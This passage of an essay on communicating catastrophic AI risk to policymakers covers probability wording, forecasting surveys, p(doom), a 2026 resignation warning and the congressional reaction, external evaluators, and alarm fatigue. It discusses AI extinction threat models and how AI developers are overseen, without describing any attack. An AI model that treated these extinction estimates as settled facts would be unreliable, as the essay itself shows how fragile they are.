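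The value of offering a remedy is more likely to transfer to policymakers. Readers of Johanna's hopeful article were more inclined to think regulation would work, and the parliamentarian who interrupted García Martínez wanted to know what to do. Concrete detail may help officials who are new to the subject, since Ashkinaze and colleagues generally found larger effects among people who knew less about the issue. But it won't necessarily get officials to open a briefing, because stories did not clearly outperform expert information in the email experiment with state legislators.

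Some officials may also stop paying attention when they hear strong words. One AI professional whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed reacted this way to "catastrophic" or "any big sounding words". A briefer can describe the mechanism first and use the word once the official knows what it refers to.

Public opinion affects officials indirectly too. García Martínez brings polls and newspaper articles to meetings because parliamentarians engage more when they see that constituents care. A message test can therefore help predict what constituents will write to their MP about, but they may write about jobs when the MP is considering a bill on loss of control.

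A briefer can reasonably open with cyberattacks for a defence committee and hospital software for a health committee. But the briefer should describe the risk's likelihood, mechanism and uncertainty the same way to both, because their members talk to each other. García Martínez warns that lawmakers notice when a briefer changes the message to suit the audience, and that the briefer loses their trust as a result.

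## Putting probability and uncertainty into words and numbers

However a briefer frames the danger, an official will want to know how likely it is. Briefers may be comfortable answering "likely" or "a real possibility" because such answers are hard to prove wrong, but two people can agree on either phrase while having quite different probabilities in mind.

### Words that hide disagreement

In March 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the wording, recalled in a 1964 CIA article, *Words of Estimative Probability*, that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked a few days later what odds the analysts had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower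 odds. Kent then asked the other board members and found that they had worked on the text together without noticing that their own estimates ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

Kent drew up a chart of five phrases, from "almost certain" (about 93%) down to "almost certainly not" (about 7%). One of the colleagues Kent called "poets" thought the chart gave language a bogus precision, and it never became an official glossary. A CIA survey from the same period, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions.

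The chart would not have helped much with catastrophic AI risk. With Kent's margins, it has no phrase for odds between 12% and 20%, or between 2% and "impossibility". Many estimates that officials hear about AI fall into those gaps.

Kent's rule for the word "possible" is more useful here. Kent wanted analysts to reserve the word, without "seriously" or "remotely" attached, for important events whose odds they could not estimate, so that readers would know to make contingency plans. Kent warned that this might not work if analysts had already dulled readers with many trivial "possibles".

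The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, adopted a fixed vocabulary for probability. In its reports, "likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. The volunteers' estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they had the table of definitions. Their estimates also varied with their politics and their views on climate change.

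Budescu and colleagues (2014) repeated the test in 24 countries and again found that readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. Printing the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

Readers understand probability phrases better when the numbers appear beside them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the American intelligence agencies' current vocabulary in an online experiment with 924 people. When the text gave the range in brackets after each phrase, 66% of interpretations matched the official definition, compared with 32% when readers had no guide. Putting the definitions behind a link or in a pop-up helped little. A glossary at the back of a briefing will probably do no better, because readers who think they know what "unlikely" means have no reason to look it up.

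The participants in these studies were not officials, and they still misread a third of the phrases that had numbers in brackets. But adding a number takes only a few characters, and a briefer who can't decide which number to add learns that it's unclear how likely the claim is.

### The answer depends on the question

Numbers also have problems when the probability is tiny or disputed. The best-known attempt to measure expert opinion on extinction is a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it brought together specialists in dangers such as AI and nuclear war with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Participants wrote out their reasons, argued in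 teams and could earn money by persuading others.

The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. In a 2024 essay against using such figures in policy, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter saying 0.25% or less and another quarter saying 12% or more.

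Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near term, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The experts were not a neutral sample. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about human extinction from AI is common.

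The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 questions that had since resolved and found the superforecasters and experts about equally accurate across all subjects. Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than a formula that extended existing trends. Both groups underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters, who gave a 2.3% chance to AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the experts gave it 8.6%. Forecasters who did well on the 38 questions were about as worried about extinction as those who did badly.

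To survey the public, the institute asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and their median estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%, or 1 in 50. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples such as the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

The odds format may not be the whole explanation, because the examples could have drawn people towards very small numbers. Either way, most respondents can't have had a settled probability in mind. An institute employee commenting on the announcement expected the tournament's own participants to be less susceptible. That is plausible, but the institute had not tested it. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, another of the institute's posts, describes a more general tendency to treat very unlikely events as impossible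 until someone asks about them, and then to give them too much weight. An official hearing about extinction risk for the first time could easily make both errors in one meeting.

Newer surveys cover different events, and their results differ enormously. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people alive, roughly 800 million, within five years. MIT's survey uses a much lower threshold.

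| Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction (2022 tournament) | 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
| AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people (institute, 2026) | 2030 | Experts 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid |
| The same | 2100 | Experts 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |
| AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or costs at least $100 billion (institute, 2026) | 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |
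| Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or comparable harm (MIT, 2026) | 2030 | 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks |

Damage of $100 billion counts as "catastrophic" in MIT's survey, while the institute calls it a "major harm event". This difference largely explains why MIT's survey gives 10% for a single risk by 2030 and the institute's gives 1% or less for all of AI. MIT also reports means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the institute reports medians.

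MIT's headline figures also depend on the assumption that no new precautions are taken. With what the survey calls pragmatic mitigations, five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. The five include environmental harm and "inequality & unemployment", which few officials would picture on hearing that AI might be catastrophic.

People who disagree sharply about one question on AI risk can come close to agreeing on another. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an eight-week project in which 22 people, some worried about AI risk and some sceptical, examined their differences. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including major population decline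 and very low well-being, their estimates were 40% and 30%. The sceptics mostly expected the trouble to come later. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, against 2045 for the worried group. Quoting only the estimates for 2100 would suggest a huge dispute about whether AI is dangerous, when much of the dispute is about timing.

### A personal "probability of doom"

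AI researchers often sum up their views in one number, called p(doom). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, though Axios gives no time frame. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which might fall well short of extinction. These estimates don't all specify the same outcome or time frame, so Amodei's higher figure does not show that he is the most pessimistic of the three.

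A p(doom) figure also omits the assumptions behind it. Someone who says 10% may think there's a 20% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century and a 50% chance that it would then kill everyone. Someone else who says 10% may be certain that superintelligence is coming and think there's a 10% chance that it would kill everyone. The first person has much more reason to oppose building it. According to Hadshar, the tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their extinction forecasts when they had to assume very powerful AI by 2070.

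It is also often unclear whether a probability estimate accounts for how people will respond to the danger. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. Governments would probably try to deflect it, so the chance of extinction might be low, but it would be a mistake to cancel the deflection mission for that reason. Forecasters can calculate the danger from an asteroid as if nobody acted, but they can't do this for AI, because people create the danger and companies work on controlling their products anyway.

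Some people who think doom is likely also dislike using p(doom). In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Eliezer Yudkowsky wants people to discuss the underlying factual questions first and give an overall guess only at the end.

Officials may not interpret a probability estimate as its author meant it. Axios notes that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Officials' own estimates can also be misunderstood. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a p(doom) of 15%, which she considered techno-optimistic.

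### Should these numbers inform policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers shouldn't rely on probability estimates of AI extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there are no past AI extinctions, and comparisons with extinct animals or the industrial revolution reveal little about superintelligence. Scientists can estimate the danger from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, and the reasons they gave in a forecasting tournament looked to Narayanan and Kapoor like speculation anyone might offer.

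A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of tiny risks are accurate, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerating them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. That forecaster would report a one-in-a-million danger as 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

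They also suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who fear AI are more likely to join the communities that produce them. Their argument about legitimacy is harder to answer than their statistical arguments. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons, and "experts feel it's about 5%" is a poor reason.

The usual reply is that a government can't escape the question by declining to answer it. Suppose a testing programme would cost $2 billion and cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth (the figures are invented). If p is the chance of the disaster without the programme, the programme is worth its cost when

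0.1 × p × $1,000 billion > $2 billion, so p > 2%

A minister who accepts those figures but rejects the programme because the risk is "too speculative" is treating the risk as smaller than 2%. Nobody can challenge that estimate because nobody wrote it down. If the minister has another reason, such as doubting that the tests would work, the discussion should be about that reason.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make judgements about probability. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and another reader asks how they can know that if the uncertainty applies in both directions. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader would like those policies to help if the risk is high, too.

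Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends giving odds for one-off events, including those involving AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree, but they object that the odds given for AI catastrophe have too little basis. There is good evidence that numbers add information in ordinary geopolitical forecasting. The Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* cites a four-year experiment, though the forecasters in it could find out whether they had been right.

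On balance, the estimates are too weak to set policy by themselves, but they are useful for checking which policies depend on them. The minister only needs to know whether the risk is above 2%, so the difference between 3% and 9% doesn't affect the decision. If the programme cost $200 million, the threshold would drop to 0.2%, and fewer experts would give estimates below it.

A briefer who quotes a number should put the event, the deadline and the people who gave it in the same sentence. For example, a briefer could write, "In 2022 the median AI expert in a forecasting tournament put the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100 at 3% (about 1 in 33), and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38% (about 1 in 260)." Given the public survey, including both the percentage and the "1 in X" figure is a sensible precaution, though nobody seems to have tested it on officials.

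### Two calculations

Suppose an adviser puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year, and a minister wants to know about the next ten years. The chance of getting through one year is 99%, so the chance of getting through all ten is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 1 − 0.904 = 0.096, or 9.6%

Adding up a 1% annual risk over ten years gives 10%, which is close enough. Over fifty years, addition gives 50%, but the correct figure is 39%. That figure assumes the risk is the same every year, which it probably isn't for AI, because both the systems and the precautions keep changing.

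The same formula shows how ambiguous a risk estimate can be without a deadline. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, while a 10% risk between now and 2100 is about 0.14% a year, a seventh as much.

In the second calculation, five hypothetical experts put a risk at 0.5% and five put it at 10%. A briefer could present these estimates in three ways.

| Presentation | What the official reads | What the official can't tell |
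|---|---|---|
| Mean | "Experts put the risk at about 5%." | That no expert believes 5% |
| Range | "Estimates run from 0.5% to 10%." | Whether most experts are in the middle or at the ends |
| Separate groups | "Five experts say 0.5%, because they expect warning signs in time. Five say 10%, because they don't." | Which group is right |

The mean also depends on which experts are asked. With eight sceptics and two worried experts, it would fall from 5.25% to 2.4% without any new evidence. Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, because a few high ones dominate the result.

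But an average is the right tool for weighing costs against benefits, as long as the official chooses the weights. At the 2% threshold in the testing example, the programme is worthwhile for an official who gives the worried group at least a 16% chance of being right, since 0.84 × 0.5% + 0.16 × 10% is about 2%. The official can only work this out from each group's estimate, so the briefing should show the estimates separately and could add the mean underneath. This also fits the COP21 experiment, in which negotiators tended to respond more to a chart showing every model's estimate.

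Reassuring claims need the same care. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that an AI system is safe to release. That part depends on seven claims all being true. To be 95% confident in it, a company would need 99.3% confidence in each claim. If the company were 95% confident in each claim, and the claims were independent, it could be only 70% confident that all seven were true.

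### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Briefers often leave out the range around an estimate because they fear it will make them look unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but when it was given as a numerical range, they trusted the figure and its source only slightly less. A vague verbal statement that the number might be higher or lower reduced trust more.

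The experiments' results favour "between 0.5% and 10%" over "there is considerable uncertainty". But the experiments were about present-day facts such as unemployment, where the range is narrow and an official body backs the number. An official may well read a range whose top is twenty times its bottom as an admission that nobody knows. The researchers also had ties to the Winton Centre, which promotes openness about uncertainty.

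For AI, that admission would be fairly accurate. It helps to state how likely something is separately from how solid the basis for that estimate is. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sun and adds that such predictions come true 19 times out of 20. Nobody can offer a record like that for extinction forecasts, and a briefer should tell the official so before a sceptical colleague does.

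### Forecasts, scenarios and worst cases

A forecast estimates how likely something is. A scenario describes what would happen if certain assumptions held, and a worst case describes the most severe outcome worth planning for. Scenarios and worst cases can be useful even when they are improbable. *AI 2027* and the high-emissions pathways in climate research are scenarios, and the UK's "reasonable worst case" for a pandemic is a planning tool. An official who takes any of these as a forecast will be too worried, and may feel misled when it doesn't come true.

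The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 figures combine two of these, which makes them easy to misquote. Its experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 in a scenario of rapid progress, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Reporting this as "experts say 10%" leaves out the condition that progress is rapid. An official who saw a one-in-four chance of rapid progress and a three-in-four chance of slow progress, with a 2% risk under slow progress, would get an overall risk of 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

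Readers can mistake an assumption for a forecast. The Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year to help decide how much weight to give future generations. Over a century that comes to 9.5%, using the formula from the first calculation. The figure later circulated as an estimate of the danger, although the technology think tank IEET points out that the review explicitly said it had no empirical basis.

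A briefer can prevent much of this by labelling each claim with "we expect", "if this happens, then" or "plan for". Kent's "possible", used without a modifier, suits a worst case that nobody can put odds on, provided the briefer doesn't also use it for several smaller dangers on the same page.

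## Who gives the warning: the September 2026 alarm in Washington

Most officials cannot check an estimate of extinction risk themselves, so they also judge the person who gives it. Members of the US Congress had to do this quickly in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, and warned that AI could kill everyone.

### The resignation and the response

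On 8 September, Jacob Coxon wrote on X that people who build AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had quit Anthropic after four months to raise the alarm, giving up equity in the company. He had spent a combined three years training AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), and his post drew more than 100 million views within days.

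Several people in the industry publicly agreed with Coxon. In a post supporting him, Evan Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, though Common Dreams also quotes Hubinger as saying that "the risk from present models is low". Another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, also said Coxon was right.

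Some news coverage changed Coxon's deadline and left out Hubinger's qualification. Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, about four years away, but Solender's article opens with warnings about "the next decade", and The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) attributes the longer deadline to Coxon. Reporters probably merged Coxon's claim with Hubinger's, which did cover ten years. Solender also quotes Hubinger's fear without the remark about present models. An official who skimmed the news could have got the date wrong and assumed the danger came from models already on sale.

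Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action, but they wanted different measures. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill to make developers build a "kill switch" into AI systems, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to pause advanced AI until a new federal body had set safety rules, and to ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams reports a poll in which 68% of likely voters supported that plan, including 63% of Republicans. The poll came out the day after Coxon's post, so it is weak evidence of the post's effect.

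Republicans were divided. Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI. According to a Reuters report carried by The Korea Daily, Senator Ted Cruz was drafting a bill on catastrophic risks with Senate Republican leader John Thune and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar. House Speaker Mike Johnson showed no urgency. The House had four working days left before the November election, and he planned a vote on data centres. In television interviews that weekend, Johnson said that the companies had a responsibility to make AI safe (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*).

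President Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Four days later he dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). The Associated Press reported that he also called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

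Some Democrats doubted the warning too. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The member still supported a select committee because it could learn about AI and spare the member's staff the work.

### What had changed by December

A draft from Senate negotiators would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That day, the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. On 4 October, less than three weeks after the "hoax" remark, Trump announced a task force called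 the "Super Intelligence Force". The Washington Examiner reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development, and on 30 November he proposed a plan for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside AI companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the plan includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one, and would let the government block training or releases.

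David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve itself instead of the public. He had already told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fears were "becoming a panic".

By 4 December Congress had enacted no law on catastrophic AI risk. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three serious proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on the growth of AI's capabilities,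 but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to be more willing to legislate, though the White House may resist.

It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. The post got members of Congress talking within days, but some were already worried about the Hugging Face incident, and Democrats then won an election in which many voters were unhappy about AI. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator quoted by ABC News, said that Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment". The resignation may have been such a moment for some members, but not for enough of them to pass a law.

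### How much a warning should count

A warning is evidence of danger only so far as people are more likely to give it when the danger is real. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, which means odds of 1 to 9 (all the figures here are invented). After a warning,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

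If the warning is twice as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, the odds become 2 to 9, and the official's estimate rises from 10% to 2/11, or 18%. If it is ten times as likely, the odds become 10 to 9 and the estimate rises to 53%. If the speaker would have given the warning either way, the estimate should stay at 10%, however frightening the words are.

| Messenger | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it isn't | Ratio | New estimate |
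|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that gains from rules | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Employee who loses money by speaking | 20% | 2% | 10 | 53% |
| Advocacy group | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 11% |
| Official body | 50% | 10% | 5 | 36% |

The company might warn about a small danger because the rules would burden its rivals, or because the warning makes its product sound powerful. The employee has a good reason to stay quiet either way, so the official learns more from the employee's warning. An advocacy group such as ControlAI exists to warn, so the official learns little from the mere fact that it is warning. An official body loses standing when it raises a false alarm, but it may also keep quiet about a real danger to avoid embarrassing a minister.

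These ratios apply only when the official has nothing but the speaker's word. If an advocacy group brings a test result that outsiders can reproduce, the official can judge the test, and the group's motives matter much less.

The 53% is also too high for Coxon, because nobody picked Coxon in advance. Suppose 2,000 employees could resign and warn the public, and each has a 1% chance of doing so if the danger is real and a 0.1% chance if it isn't. The ratio for any particular employee is still ten. But even if the danger isn't real, there is an 86% chance that at least one of them will do so. News that "an employee has resigned and warned us" should therefore raise the official's estimate only from 10% to about 11%.

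The number of people who speak up is more informative. In this example, the official should expect about 20 resignations if the danger is real and two if it isn't. Public agreement from Hubinger, Marks and Turner therefore adds some weight to Coxon's warning, although people who work in the same field share much of their evidence and may influence each other. VandeHei and Allen also cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, but "many" could mean thirty people or a thousand. Congress would learn more from an anonymous survey of all the staff, run by someone outside the companies, than from another resignation.

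Giving up money shows that a speaker is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Coxon's post made a claim about what AI developers believe. Other developers could confirm that claim from their own experience, but they could not settle whether the belief was correct. The size of the sacrifice also matters. Solender gives no value for the equity, and technology companies usually grant shares over several years, so someone who leaves after four months may lose mostly future gains. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so they gave up less by agreeing.

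The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described the warnings as little more than fear of data centres and change. At the time, the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic and had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. If an official in that position would dismiss the warning 95% of the time when there is no danger and 85% of the time when there is danger, the dismissal should lower a 10% estimate of the probability of danger only to 9%.

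It also shows why it is a mistake to discount a danger because somebody exaggerated it. The senior Democrat may have heard so many extreme predictions that another one is no evidence either way. In that case, the Democrat's estimate of the risk should not change. It should fall only if people are less likely to make such predictions when the danger is real, which would be strange. An official can reasonably trust a speaker less without lowering their estimate of the risk.

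### Testing the charge of rent-seeking

Cruz told Raw Story, in *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), that the warnings looked like rent-seeking (profiting from government favours instead of better products) by giant companies that wanted the government to protect their market dominance. Yet less than two weeks earlier, he had been drafting a bill on catastrophic risks. Senator Rick Scott said that businesses ask for regulation when they don't want competition, and Senator Ted Budd wondered whether the companies were creating demand for their own security products.

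The charge doesn't fit Coxon, who no longer worked for either company, had given up equity and accused both of acting irresponsibly. It fits the executives better. Sacks argues that large AI companies can absorb the fixed costs of regulation and small ones can't. A $20 million audit, for example, would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion a year and 40% at one that earns $50 million. Some supporters of regulation share this worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for opposing rules but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them.

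Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei had answered the charge in August by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the largest developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain size. An exempt company doesn't pay for the audit, so the fixed-cost argument doesn't apply to it. But safety advocates point out that small models can be dangerous too, especially if users can download them and remove the guardrails.

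The best evidence for the charge is a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law. Sacks objected that the bill reached too far. It treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier system, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) describes his concern that this definition would eventually cover many startups. If both criticisms are right, the bill would have placed a light burden on Anthropic and a heavy one on its future rivals, which is consistent with regulatory capture.

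Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legal language and left out some things the company wanted, partly because its ideas about pacing were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, found this reply inadequate, arguing that a company that circulates a draft shows what it would settle for. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic then promised to revise the text. Six weeks later, Amodei's plan included government power to block training as well as releases. The episode suggests that commercial interests can influence what a company asks for.

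In September, Sacks also argued that the companies were free to slow down without a new approval process (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He accused them of wanting an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and said product liability should keep them in line. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and an agreement between them to slow down could be illegal.

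Still, Sacks is right that voluntary restraint would make the warning more believable. According to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. A six-week delay sets a company back, but a company might also accept that much to protect its reputation.

Regulatory capture is an objection to a particular rule. An official who finds it convincing can rewrite or reject the rule, but still has to decide how likely the danger is. The December bills differ in how far the objection applies to them. MONITOR's licences could favour companies that can afford to apply. SAFE would make developers liable for harm their models cause others through unintended actions, which is close to what Sacks wanted, and it would be odd for a company to seek that out of self-interest.

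### Making the messenger easier to trust

Lawyers give extra weight to a statement against interest, meaning one that harms the person making it. A briefer can look for such statements besides resignations. A company's warning counts for more if the company backs a rule that would bind it and exempt its smaller rivals. An advocacy group is more believable when it volunteers evidence that weakens its case.

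Disclosing who paid for a briefing also helps the official judge how likely the briefer was to say the same thing without that funding, though it doesn't make the claims more accurate. A phrase like "Supported by philanthropic donors" covers only who paid. A useful disclosure also states what the funder wants from the official and whether the funder could change the text.

The most ambitious remedy is to let outsiders see the evidence inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase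 of embedded assessments*. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Sacks questioned METR's independence in September, but METR has since contradicted Anthropic in public. In November it estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so officials can read METR's conclusion but have to take much of the reasoning on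 trust.

A company's power to block publication weakens an evaluator's reassurances more than its warnings. Suppose an evaluator would publish a warning 60% of the time if a danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. A warning would raise an official's estimate of the danger from 10% to 40%, and a report without one would lower it to 4.7%. If the company blocked half of all warnings, a published warning would still raise the estimate to 40%, because warnings would still be six times as likely when the danger is real. But a report without a warning would lower the estimate only to 7.6%, since the official couldn't tell whether the evaluator had found nothing or the company had blocked the warning. Evaluators can reduce this problem by stating how much the company removed and whether the missing material supports their conclusion.

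It also matters who hires the evaluators. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House task force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. An auditor who wants the same contract next year has a reason to be lenient. The SAFE AI Act would avoid this by using government evaluators, but they would answer to an administration whose president has called the danger a hoax.

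## Why repeated warnings lose their effect

Alarm fatigue, in which an official responds less to the fifth warning than to the first, can have three causes. The official may have lost trust after earlier warnings did not come true. An official who still trusts the people giving the warnings may have got used to hearing them or may be busy with something else. People often treat these causes as one problem, but they call for different remedies.

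### Most good warnings are false

When an event is rare, most warnings of it will be false even if the forecasters do their job well. Suppose a valley has a 2% chance of a serious flood in any year. Forecasters warn of 90% of floods, but also issue a warning in 10% of the years without one (all the figures are invented). Over 1,000 years the valley would have about 20 floods, 18 of them with a warning. It would also have 980 years without a flood, and 98 of those would bring a false alarm:

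98 ÷ (98 + 18) = 84%

So 84% of the warnings are false, although the forecasters' false positive rate is only 10%. That rate is the share of quiet years in which they issue a warning, not the share of warnings that are false.

A false alarm therefore doesn't prove that the warning was bad, or that acting on it was a mistake. The usual rule is to act when

probability of the event > cost of acting ÷ loss avoided by acting

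After a warning, the chance of a flood in the valley is 18 in 116, or about 16%. If an evacuation costs $5 million and avoids $100 million in losses when a flood comes, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%. The mayor should therefore evacuate after every warning, even though about five evacuations in six will be unnecessary. The 2% threshold for the AI testing programme came from the same rule.

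Forecasters could reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but they would miss more floods. For example, a stricter system might give a false alarm in 2% of quiet years but catch only 60% of floods.

| Over 1,000 years | Original system | Stricter system |
|---|---|---|
| Floods with a warning | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| False alarms | 98 | About 20 |
| Share of warnings that are false | 84% | 62% |
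| Cost of evacuations | $580 million | $160 million |
| Losses from floods without a warning | $200 million | $800 million |
| Total cost | $780 million | $960 million |

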